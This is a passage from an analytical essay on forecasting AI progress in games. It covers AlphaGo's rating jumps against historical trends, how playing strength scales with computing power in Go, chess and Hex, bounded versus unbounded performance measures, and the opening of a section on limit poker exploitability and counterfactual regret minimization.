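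Real handicap games between programs provide a separate check. Okun's report from the event where Master played Ke cites David Silver, who led the project, for the handicaps DeepMind measured. AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

The next table compares these figures with Elo. The comparison starts in March 2012, when Zen reached 6 dan, and assumes that the programs of that time had Crazy Stone's Elo rating of 1,900. It does not correct for hardware or self-play.

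| Program | Years ahead, at 200 Elo a year | Years ahead, at 230 Elo a year | Years ahead, at one handicap stone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Master | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 11 | 9 | No figure |

Measured in handicap stones, AlphaGo Fan was almost exactly on trend and Master was five years ahead. Measured in Elo, with a trend of 200 points a year, Master was ten years ahead. The two measures differ because a stone was worth about 310 Elo points between the earlier programs and AlphaGo Fan, 200 between Fan and Lee, and 370 between Lee and Master.

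Yudkowsky was therefore right that the choice of scale matters a great deal. But the jump still appears when measured in stones, the scale he distrusted. Programs gained ten stones in a period when the trend predicted five.

The handicap figures may be too high. Silver warned that they may not convert into human handicaps, and professionals suggested this is because AlphaGo plays slack moves when it is ahead. A version that starts with three free stones may therefore give much of that advantage away. Notes on the same talk in the forum thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph* also include the warning that handicaps between programs don't predict strength against people.

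### Beating the champion and leaving him behind

A poster in the forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* (2016) gives Lee's rating as 3,518 on the list that DeepMind used for its scale. That is about 1,620 points above Crazy Stone, or eight years of progress at 200 points a year. On that trend, a program would have matched Lee in 2020, so AlphaGo was four years early. Subtracting two years for hardware, as Christiano did, reduces the lead to two years.

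People who extrapolated from ranks were more surprised. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo arrived about eight years ahead of that forecast. Yuandong Tian, who worked on Facebook's Darkforest, writes in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016) that people had once expected the gap to the top professionals to take at least 10 to 30 years to close.

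AlphaGo departed further from the trend after the Lee match. Its rating rose by 1,446 points in the 19 months between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, a gain that would have taken seven years at the old rate. A chart of ranks could not have shown this, because ranks stop at 9 dan. The Korean Go association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9 dan after it beat Lee, and the Chinese association made it a professional 9 dan after it beat Ke, although its rating had risen by about 1,100 points between the two awards.

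*truth from zero* (2017) notes that AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points above the best human players. It is hard to say how much of this margin is real, because so few of the games behind it involved people. Master's 60 wins give a lower bound on its strength. If it had won fewer than 95 percent of such games on average, it would have had less than a one in 20 chance of winning 60 in a row. A 95 percent score means a lead of about 500 points. If its opponents averaged 3,400, Master was probably at least 3,900 in fast games, which is about five years ahead of trend. The other 950 points or so of its rating depend on games against other programs.

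There is direct evidence that such games exaggerate strength. In March 2016, posters in the forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* discussed a DeepMind slide and a rating of around 4,500 for the version that had just beaten Lee. One pointed out that even at 4,000 it would have had a 78 percent chance of winning 5–0. DeepMind's later paper, which used the match result, put the same version at 3,739.

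A Go programmer in the thread, pasky, wrote that a new version that beats its predecessor 75 percent of the time often scores only 52 percent against an outside opponent. The first result implies a gain of about 190 Elo points, while the second implies about 14, assuming the old version was level with that opponent. He expected the effect to be smaller for very strong programs, but said experiments were difficult and more matches against people would give a better idea.

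The gain from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee was about 1,350 points on the slide and 595 after the correction. If the later gains in the published ratings are inflated by the same factor, AlphaGo Zero's true rating was about 4,400, which put it about seven years ahead of trend. That correction is probably too large, because AlphaGo Zero had a new network and training method, so its games against AlphaGo Lee were less like a program playing a slightly better copy of itself. Christiano's range of seven to nine years seems about right on a cautious reading of either rating, and his final estimate of ten years is easier to defend if one trusts DeepMind's published ratings.

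### Hardware, data and people

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued between the Fan and Lee matches that AlphaGo was less of a jump than it looked. Earlier Go programs came from one or two people with modest computers, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and an enormous cluster. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore meant comparing the best a large team could do with a lot of computing power to the best a small team could do with little.

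His strongest evidence came from DeepMind's first Nature paper, which tested an early version of AlphaGo on different hardware at two seconds a move:

| GPUs | Ordinary processors | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Better hardware alone raised the same program's rating by almost 1,000 points, from amateur to professional strength. Brundage inferred that human skill covers a fairly narrow band of the possible levels. He suggested that if the project had started 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman because computers would have been faster.

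The second GPU added 557 points, though, and the next 278 added 430 between them. With one GPU, the program probably couldn't run enough network evaluations in two seconds, so that row is a poor measure of the method. On eight GPUs, AlphaGo was about 990 points above Crazy Stone. The cluster of 176 GPUs added only 250 more, or a little over a year of progress on the old trend. Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo on a single machine won all but one of 500 games against the other leading programs, so the large cluster can't account for most of its lead over them.

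Hardware during play explains even less of the later improvement. Master and AlphaGo Zero were far stronger than AlphaGo Lee, though each ran on four TPUs, a twelfth as many.

In training, AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move of its 4.9 million practice games. At 200 moves a game, that comes to roughly 4,500 days of play in three days, which would take about 1,500 machines if each played one game at a time. No individual programmer had anything like this much computing power. A forecaster who tracked only the computers that programs used in matches would have seen the hardware shrink while the computation used in training grew.

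Brundage also thought that AlphaGo's strength might come partly from its large collection of human games, and that learning entirely from self-play would be more impressive. AlphaGo Zero did learn entirely from self-play, so human games can't explain its strength.

Adjusting for the size of the effort makes AlphaGo easier to explain afterwards, but a forecaster extending the trend in 2014 couldn't have made that adjustment. They didn't know when a large, well-funded team would take up Go or how many GPUs it would use. DeepMind started the project around that year and didn't announce a result until 2016.

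Still, the forecaster could have counted the people already working on Go programs. Christiano argued in 2021 that rapid progress was possible because so few people had invested in the game. In a small field, a rich newcomer can do in two years what hobbyists would have done in ten, and specialists had discussed that possibility before AlphaGo appeared. The old trend could inform only a forecast for the field as it was, so it was reasonable to make a second forecast for what would happen if a company like Google joined in, and to guess how likely that was.

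### The odds before the Lee Sedol match

After AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, forecasters had a recent rating for AlphaGo itself. When Aja Huang of DeepMind announced the AlphaGo paper on the computer Go mailing list, Zen's author replied that AlphaGo must be 9 dan on KGS. Another member, Hideki, asked when it would gain another 400 Elo.

AlphaGo's rating of 3,144 was 374 points below Lee Sedol's, which gave it an expected score of about 10 percent per game and about a 1 percent chance of winning a five-game match. Yet on 8 March, the day before the first game, users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open put its chances of winning the match at 65 percent, and Metaculus had 64 percent. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks.

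A 65 percent chance of winning the match requires about a 58 percent chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a rating about 55 points above Lee's. The forecasters were implicitly assuming that AlphaGo had gained about 430 points in the five months since it played Fan, more than two years of progress at the old rate. By DeepMind's later figures, it had gained 595. The forecasters underestimated the gain, but they were much closer than anyone who assumed that the published rating hadn't changed or had risen at the old rate.

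They had some reason to expect a big improvement. The published version was months old, DeepMind was still working on it, and the company had publicly challenged Lee. Lee had seen the same news and said he was confident of winning.

Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo only a 20 percent chance. When a reader pointed to the sites' overall odds of 65 percent, he replied that he had meant only the superforecasters. The overall odds show that by March the wider crowd no longer considered a win over Lee unlikely, though superforecasters may still have. Most of the surprise had come in January, with the news about Fan.

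### Progress inside DeepMind

AlphaGo's public record is a few matches months apart, so a chart of it can show sudden jumps even if the program improved a little every week. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether progress also jumped inside DeepMind, and how good the company's second-best attempt was. DeepMind hasn't published enough about its discarded designs to answer this.

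The evidence is mixed on whether DeepMind's programs improved gradually or in jumps. The slide from March 2016 labelled the version that played Fan as number 13 and the one that beat Lee as number 18, which suggests several smaller steps between the matches. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly during training. But they also found that two changes to the network's design each added around 600 points. One was using a residual network, a type that came from image recognition, and the other was merging the policy and value networks. A chart of the ratings of DeepMind's best program might well have jumped when its researchers first tried these changes.

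How smooth progress looks also depends on the time between measurements. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero passed through every level from random moves to far beyond Lee. Its progress would have looked steady to an engineer who checked every hour, but like a single jump to someone who checked once a week.

Outsiders couldn't see any of these charts in time to use them. DeepMind kept the Fan result private for over three months. If AlphaGo improved at its average pace between the two matches, it would have gained about 400 points in that time, more than the gap between the published version and Lee. The company also tested Master in secret. According to The Korea Times (2017), people suspected from its style of play that it was a new AlphaGo, and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis confirmed this after the games.

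By the end of the Lee match, a forecaster could nevertheless have found a usable trend using only the first Nature paper, Lee's rating and the match score. AlphaGo's 4–1 win implies a rating about 240 points above Lee's, or 3,760, which is a gain of about 615 points since October 2015. Extending this pace to January 2017 gives about 4,900, close to the 4,858 at which DeepMind later rated Master.

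A trend based on two points is unreliable, and this one came close for January 2017 by luck. If Lee had won one more game, the same calculation would have given about 4,400 for that month. Extending the original line to October 2017 gives almost 6,000, about 800 points above AlphaGo Zero's rating. Still, any of these forecasts would have been better than assuming a return to 200 points a year, which gives 3,900 for January 2017. DeepMind's own pace was the more useful guide, but nobody outside the company could measure it until AlphaGo had beaten the champion.

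## Playing strength as a function of computing power

DeepMind had far more computing power than earlier Go programmers. A chart of playing strength by year therefore doesn't separate how much computing power programmers had from how well they used it. A forecaster could instead plot strength against computing power. If that curve is steady, it shows how much computing power a champion-level program needs, and the forecaster only has to estimate when someone will use that much.

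### The record in chess and Go

Thompson, Ge and Manso drew this chart for both games in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990, and fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of the computing power each program used in play. The last row of the table shows the error in computing power divided by its yearly growth.

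| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Rating points gained per tenfold computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of the variation in ratings that the line explains (R²) | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Typical error of the line (residual standard error) | 180 points | 396 points |
| The same error in computing power | 0.7 factors of ten | 1.6 factors of ten |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 95% |
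| The same error in years | about 5 | about 5½ |

The two slopes are almost equal, and both are somewhat above the Deep Blue team's 1995 estimate, quoted by Thompson and colleagues, of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. The scatter around the line is much larger for Go. The error there is 1.6 factors of ten, so a forecaster who knew the line and a champion's rating could still easily be wrong by a factor of 40 about the computing power needed to reach that rating. In chess the factor is between 5 and 6. Measured in years, the two errors are about the same size, but only because Go programs moved to faster machines so quickly.

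If a forecaster had used the Go line in March 2012, Zen had just reached 6 dan, or about 2600 European points. A professional 9 dan has 2940, and closing the 340-point gap requires about 24 times as much computing power, which takes 4.8 years at 95 percent growth a year. The forecaster would therefore have predicted professional 9 dan strength at the start of 2017, within a year of AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. However, the typical error of five and a half years either way gives a range from 2011, before the forecast was made, to 2022.

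Nobody could have drawn this line in 2012, because the sample includes AlphaGo, which came later. A few programs with extreme ratings and hardware can change the slope of a fitted line considerably, so a line through the programs available in 2012 would probably have had a different slope.

Few Go programs had ratings, so Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rank from its opponents' ranks and the handicaps, then converted the rank with the European table. They call the result Elo, but most of the numbers must be European points, and the gap between ranks on that scale shrinks to 30 points among professionals. In winning odds, the step from 2600 to 2940 is worth about 810 Elo points. Someone who took the Elo label literally would divide 810 by 246, get 3.3 factors of ten, and forecast 2023 instead of 2017. The scale changes again at the top, where the paper gives AlphaGo Zero a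 rating of 5135. That rating can't come from the European table, because its formula stops working at 3300.

The R² of 0.88 for chess isn't the share of progress caused by faster computers, because programmers improved their software over the same decades and a fitted line includes any simultaneous improvement in the effect of computing power. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on engineers' own experiments, but they also compared changes in rating with changes in computing power, which removes the shared upward trend. In chess, the gain fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and changes in computing power explained 3 percent of the variation in rating changes. The relationship remained stronger in Go, at 209 points and 24 percent. This comparison can understate the effect of computing power, since programmers may need time to make use of a new machine.

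Computing power was also quite closely correlated with the year. The year alone accounts for 88 percent of the variation in chess programs' computing power (on a logarithmic scale) and 74 percent in Go. Most of the information a forecaster could get from plotting playing strength against computing power was therefore already available from plotting it against the year.

### Running one Go program at many speeds

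Historical data compare different programs by different people, so a cleaner test is to run one program with different amounts of computation. In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) did this with their own Monte Carlo Go program, Pachi. They gave it between 15,625 and 8 million playouts per move against Fuego, which always had 550,000. Each doubling of Pachi's playouts added about 100 Elo points in the middle of this range and about 50 at the high end, with no sign of a plateau.

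Grace describes a similar experiment from 2008 with MoGo, then a leading program, and the much weaker FatMan. Again, each doubling of playouts added roughly 100 points, and less as the programs got stronger. The two programs started out about equally strong, with MoGo at 64 playouts per move and FatMan at 1,024. MoGo's better method was therefore worth a sixteenfold increase in playouts, or four doublings.

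Diminishing gains can shift a forecast by years. If a program needs 500 more rating points and gains 100 per doubling of computing power, it needs five doublings, or 32 times as much computing power. At 50 points per doubling, it needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much. If computing power doubles every year, the two forecasts are five years apart.

The gain from extra computing power also depends on how it is arranged. Pachi scaled well on one machine, but spreading its search over a cluster was less efficient. Against Fuego, Pachi gained 200 points when it went from 2 machines to 128, or only 33 per doubling. This may help explain why MoGo, on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores, did only about as well against professionals in 2008 as Crazy Stone did on eight cores. On the historical line, the larger machine would have had an advantage of about 640 points.

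In self-play the same step from 2 to 128 machines looked like 340 points. Going from one processor core to two gained 380 points in self-play and 150 against Fuego. Baudiš and Gailly call the usual practice of reporting only self-play results rather misleading. (Baudiš uses the name pasky, so he is presumably the programmer who warned about this effect in the forum discussion of AlphaGo's ratings.)

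Some diminishing returns come from the rank scale. According to a post in the forum thread *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, doubling Crazy Stone's thinking time was worth 0.87 of a rank at 3 dan and 0.63 at 6 dan. But a one-rank advantage gives better odds of winning at higher ranks, and under the European formula the two gains are worth about 111 and 115 Elo points. A forecaster who counted ranks would have concluded that extra computing power was losing its value, while one who used Elo would have seen almost no change. The rank scale can't explain Pachi's decline, which was already measured in Elo.

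### Hex on boards of different sizes

The most complete curves of playing strength against compute come from Hex, a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws, and a larger board makes the game harder.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero's method of learning from self-play. He saved 2,800 versions during training and had versions trained on the same board size play one another. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he set perfect play at zero and measured every other rating as a distance below it.

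Jones plotted the best rating that any network reached with each amount of training computation. The curve has the same three parts on every board. At first, adding computation doesn't help, and the networks play no better than random. Then the rating climbs by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation, until it levels off at perfect play.

A toy model fits the steep part of the curve. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the player with the highest number wins. A player's Bradley–Terry strength in this model is its computing power, so a player with twice as much computing power as its opponent wins two games out of three, which is roughly what Jones found.

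Jones also gives rules for how the curve moves when the board grows by one row and column:

- The computation needed for perfect play rises sevenfold.
- The computation needed to do any better than random rises fourfold.
- The distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 points.

These rules are inconsistent. If ratings climb 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, then moving the start of the climb fourfold and the end sevenfold would widen the rating gap between them by only about 120 points. Jones's fitted parameters also move the point of perfect play about sevenfold, but they move the start only about twofold and widen the gap by 270 points. The fitted parameters are more plausible, since they put the gap on the 9×9 board at 1,860 points, close to the figure of about 2,000 that Jones gives elsewhere.

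With the fitted parameters, one can forecast results for an 11×11 board, which Jones didn't test. If b is the board size and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, the rating on the climb is

510 × log10(C) − 430 × b − 4,400,

but never below random play, at 570 − 270 × b, or above zero. For b = 11, random play is at −2,400. The climb starts where the two formulas are equal, at about 1.6 × 10^13 operations, and reaches perfect play at about 8 × 10^17.

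| Operations in training | Rating on 9×9 | Forecast for 11×11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | −1,860 (random) | −2,400 (random) |
| 10^13 | −1,640 | −2,400 (random) |
| 10^14 | −1,130 | −1,990 |
| 10^15 | −620 | −1,480 |
| 10^16 | −110 | −970 |
| 10^17 | 0 (perfect) | −460 |
| 10^18 | 0 (perfect) | 0 (perfect) |

Training to near-perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. Increasing the board size by two steps multiplies that time by 49, so the 11×11 board should take about six days. That estimate depends on how Jones measured the ratings. When he rated each network only by its games against a single top network, the fit changed, and the estimate for perfect play on 11×11 rose to about 4.5 × 10^18 operations, more than five times the earlier estimate.

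Suppose a team works only on the 11×11 board and multiplies its training computation by ten every year, starting from 10^11 operations. Its programs don't improve for two years. They gain 410 points in the third year, then 510 points a year until they play perfectly. The team's method and the growth rate of its computing power stay the same throughout, but on a chart of playing strength by year, progress seems to start suddenly. AI Impacts' method would divide the third year's gain by an earlier rate of zero, so the discontinuity would be infinite.

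Plotting strength against computing power instead of years doesn't help this team, because its computing power grows by the same factor every year and the two charts have the same shape. The team would have to train on smaller boards first. Jones tested how well this works by fitting the curve to smaller boards and predicting the larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as he added more boards. He also wondered whether strength would spike at some amount of computation or board size, but he found no spikes.

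A network trained from scratch starts with random moves, but Go programs had moved beyond random play decades before 2015 and were already improving, so that starting point does not explain AlphaGo's jump. Go is also played on a smaller 9×9 board, where Thompson and colleagues note that programs using the Monte Carlo method first reached 1 dan. That was a useful early sign for the large board, but small-board results could not be used to predict the effect of a method that nobody had tried on either board.

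Jones's results do help with another problem in the Go record, which is that programs can use computing power in training as well as in play. On the 9×9 Hex board, ten times as much training let a network reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the computation during play. Thompson and colleagues count only the computing power a Go program has during the game, so on their chart the strength a program gains from training seems to require almost no computing power. This is probably one reason for the large scatter.

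### Other games and other slopes

Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. A player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Even so, strength grew as the 0.55th power of training computation in both games, which is 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. This trend held until the programs were close to perfect play.

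Jones's results for Hex correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why this is so much higher than theirs. The reason could be the game, or it could be that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while they only made theirs wider.

| Game | Source | Where the computing power went | Elo per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, many programs | Thompson and colleagues | Play | 242 | 45 times |
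| Go, Pachi in mid-range | Baudiš and Gailly | Play | about 330 | 16 times |
| Go, Pachi at the high end | Baudiš and Gailly | Play | about 170 | about 250 times |
| Hex | Jones | Training | 510 | 6 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Neumann and Gros | Training | 220 | 66 times |

A forecaster with no data for a new game can't safely assume that playing strength will rise with computing power at the same rate as in another game. In this table, the increase in computing power needed for ten-to-one odds of winning ranges from 6 times to about 250 times, and for Pachi alone it ranges from 16 to 250 times.

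The experiments also suggest that a program's network may be the wrong size for the amount of computation used to train it. In Connect Four and Pentago, the best network size grew steadily with training computation. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks far smaller than this trend would predict. If the same trend held for Go and chess, DeepMind could have used networks up to 100 times larger and got a stronger program from the same amount of training computation. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this because the games and the type of network differ, and because a smaller network runs faster during a game. Still, a better choice of network size is one way that strength could jump with no increase in computing power.

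Larger networks sometimes play worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks of increasing size on checkers and on Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings got higher ratings, so the programs hadn't reached perfect play.

Their explanation is that both games end with a nearly empty board. Many matches therefore finish in the same few positions, which appear very often in training. In Oware, the larger networks evaluated these late positions more accurately and early ones less accurately. The largest network at first improved on early positions, then lost some of that improvement. The gain on late positions is worth less than the loss on early ones, because a program can solve most late positions by search, while the opening decides many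 games.

The evidence is weaker for checkers, where the mix of positions changes more gradually. In Oware, removing the late positions from training didn't stop the decline. Players only add pieces in Connect Four and Pentago, so the endings stay varied. Go and chess usually end with many pieces on the board, so the same decline may not occur there. But someone who had tested only the smaller Oware networks would have seen playing strength rise steadily with size and predicted further gains beyond the size at which it peaked.

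Neumann and Gros found that in Connect Four and Pentago, a network's error on positions with known answers poorly predicted how its playing strength would grow. Tracking how accurately a network evaluates positions may therefore be no safer than tracking game results.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

So far the vertical axis has mostly been Elo, but people usually ask whether a program will beat the champion, and win rate follows a very different curve. In the 11×11 Hex forecast, a program trained with 10^16 operations would win about 0.4 percent of its games against perfect play. With 10^17 operations it would win 7 percent, and with 10^18 it would win half. The Elo rating rises steadily for thousands of points before the win rate becomes noticeable.

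*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer who multiplies spending on computing power every year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both improve as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, but the first improves faster. On any performance measure with an upper limit, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

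A win rate against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100 percent, but Bradley–Terry strength and Elo have no built-in limit. If two chess programs both start 400 points below the human champion, and the richer team's program gains 100 points a year while the other gains 50, the first will match the champion in four years and the second in eight, assuming the champion's rating stays constant.

| Year | Richer team's lead in Elo | Its score against the champion | The other program's score | Difference in score |
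|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 50% | 24% | 26 points |
| 8 | 400 | 91% | 50% | 41 points |
| 16 | 800 | 99.9% | 91% | 9 points |
| 24 | 1,200 | almost 100% | 99% | 1 point |

The richer team's Elo lead grows every year, but its lead in results against the champion peaks around year 8 and then almost disappears. Both measures are correct. People who only want a program that beats the champion can stop paying for progress after a while, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the champion. The stronger program is still needed to win a tournament between programs.

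Elo is limited in a finite game because nobody can play better than perfectly. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the limit depends on the game and on whether draws are possible. On the smaller Hex boards, Jones's programs reached the rating ceiling with a few hours of training. He also found that more search during play raises a trained network's Elo only up to a plateau. Ratings can therefore stop rising with one kind of computing power when more of another kind would still raise them.

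The same problem arises outside games. The evaluation group METR measures AI models by how long a person would need for the software tasks the models can complete half of the time. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two engineers who use such models. One checks the code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks, a number that can't fall below zero. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks, and task length has no obvious limit.

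They illustrate this with a leading model whose task length doubles every seven months and a fixed-budget model that follows the same path at about 55 percent of the speed. Both start level with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Working their formulas through gives these figures:

| Time since GPT-4 | Task length, leading model | Task length, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, leading model | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
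|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 10 years | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | almost 100% | 97% |

The curves are presented as stylised, not as forecasts, and a task of 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, is well beyond anything METR has tested. Still, both measures come from the same assumed trend, and after ten years the leading model is 200 times ahead of the trailing one on one measure and practically level with it on the other.

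Grace wrote in 2013 that progress which is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. A bounded measure such as win rate misleads forecasters most near its two ends. A program that scores 0.1 percent against the champion and one that scores 1 percent both look hopeless, but they are 400 Elo points apart, which is eight years of progress at 50 points a year. It makes more sense to extrapolate the trend in Elo and then convert the result to a win rate.

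### New methods and sudden spending

A compute-to-strength curve shows how strongly a particular method plays at different levels of computing power, and a new method can change both its height and its slope. Before 2006, faster processors did little to strengthen Go programs. A forecaster who had measured the slope then could have concluded that no realistic computer would ever be fast enough. Monte Carlo search made the slope steep within a year or two. Later, AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee while playing on a twelfth as many chips, a reduction that would cause a loss of about 265 points according to the historical line.

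The curve also doesn't account for how much anyone will spend. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997, then fell because nobody needed such a machine after Kasparov lost. In Go, the cost peaked first in 2008, when MoGo's programmers borrowed supercomputers, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee. A line through the yearly averages would have missed both peaks. It could also miss a slowdown, and Thompson and colleagues worry that progress will get much more expensive if chips stop getting cheaper.

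At the usual growth of 95 percent a year, Go programs needed about ten years to get a thousand times more computing power. A rich company can buy that much at once. On the historical trend, a thousandfold increase adds about 740 points, more than twice the 340 that separated Zen from a professional 9 dan in 2012. So a forecaster could have predicted that if somebody gave Go programs a thousand times more computing power, they would soon reach professional level.

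That prediction would have looked very good in 2016, but partly by luck. MoGo's programmers had already run the old method on a supercomputer, and the program still needed a nine-stone handicap. AlphaGo was far ahead of the other programs even on a single machine.

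## Limit poker, measured by distance from perfect play

Ranks and ratings compare players, so they don't show how far the best player is from perfect play. In one form of poker, researchers can calculate that distance exactly. It is called exploitability, and it is zero for perfect play, which makes it a ratio scale in Stevens's terms.

The game is heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Before each hand, the dealer puts in half a big blind and the other player puts in a full big blind, which is a fixed amount. The players take turns to fold, call or raise, with fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. If nobody folds, the better hand wins the pot. Poker researchers call each hand a game and give results in mbb/g, or thousandths of a big blind per game.

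### Best responses and exploitability

Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent's best response is to play paper every time, which wins half of the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest. If each game is worth one point, the opponent gains an average of 0.25 points per game, and that amount is the biased player's exploitability. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because no opponent can gain anything on average. If both players do this, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

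Even in this small game, a more exploitable player can get better results against a particular opponent. The player who always chooses paper beats the biased player, while the equilibrium player only breaks even. But always choosing paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because scissors would beat it every time.

In poker the dealer has an advantage, so researchers average over both seats:

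exploitability = (b₁ + b₂) / 2,

where b₁ and b₂ are the best response's average winnings per hand as dealer and as non-dealer. A player who always folds loses half a big blind as dealer and a whole one otherwise, which gives an exploitability of 750 mbb/g. Always raising is much worse, at 3,698, according to Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

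An equilibrium strategy can do better than break even in poker, because opponents make plain mistakes such as folding hands they should play.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most of the leading poker programs came to rely on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method that researchers at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. The computer plays both sides and repeats these steps many times:

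1. At every decision point, each player starts by choosing among the available actions at random. A decision point covers all the situations that look the same to the player, whatever cards the opponent holds.
2. The computer works out what each action would have earned on average against the opponent's current strategy, and subtracts what the player's current mix of actions earned. The difference is the regret for that action.
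3. It weights the regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead to that point, as if the player had been trying to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part. It then adds the result to a running total for the action.
4. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If there are none, the player chooses at random again.

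Say folding would lose 1 big blind, calling would win 0.5 and raising would win 1.1. A random choice earns 0.2 on average, so the regrets are −1.2, 0.3 and 0.9. In the next round the player calls a quarter of the time, raises three quarters of the time and never folds. The opponent's strategy changes too. If raising then starts to lose money, its total regret falls and the player raises less.

The strategies may keep swinging back and forth, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When neither player could have done much better in hindsight, their average strategies must be close to an equilibrium.

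CFR also needs much less memory than linear programming, the earlier method. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of decision points, while linear programming's grows with the square of that number. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) traces the effect on the size of solvable games. In 2005 the largest was Rhode Island hold'em, a game invented by researchers, with 3.9 million decision points. By 2012 it was a simplified form of limit hold'em with 38 billion. The full game has 13.8 trillion, even after merging hands that differ only in their suits.

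Until 2014, limit poker had too many possible situations to solve directly, so programmers treated similar hands as identical, solved the resulting smaller game, and used its strategy in the real one. They knew how close the strategy was to an equilibrium in the smaller game, but not in real poker.

### Luck and the lack of ranks

Poker players never had a ladder of ranks like Go's, probably because luck hides differences in skill for so long. A strong professional aims to win about 50 mbb/g from a weaker opponent, or a twentieth of a big blind per hand. The result of a hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, 100 times that edge, so it takes about 27,000 hands to distinguish the edge from chance, or 135 hours at 200 hands an hour. In Go, about 14 games would distinguish a 6 dan from a 5 dan.

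Elo ratings don't solve the problem, because a player's chance of finishing ahead depends on the length of the match. An edge of 50 mbb/g gives a 59 percent chance of being ahead after 500 hands, equivalent to a lead of 62 Elo points. After 100,000 hands, the same edge gives a 99.9 percent chance, equivalent to a lead of about 1,240 points.

### Polaris against the professionals

The University of Alberta's program Polaris played two public matches against professionals, in 2007 and 2008. To reduce the effect of luck, two people played separate copies of Polaris in different rooms. Both rooms used the same cards with the seats swapped, so each person's cards went to Polaris in the other room. To win a 500-hand session, a side had to finish 25 big blinds ahead.

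In July 2007 Phil Laak and Ali Eslami won two sessions against Polaris, lost one and drew one. Their total profit was $395, or 39.5 big blinds in almost 4,000 hands, and the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference between the teams. A year later an improved Polaris played a group of specialists that included Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals considered the best player of this game. Polaris won three sessions, lost two and drew one. The university's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* reports that Polaris lost one session by 25.5 big blinds, just over the margin for a draw.

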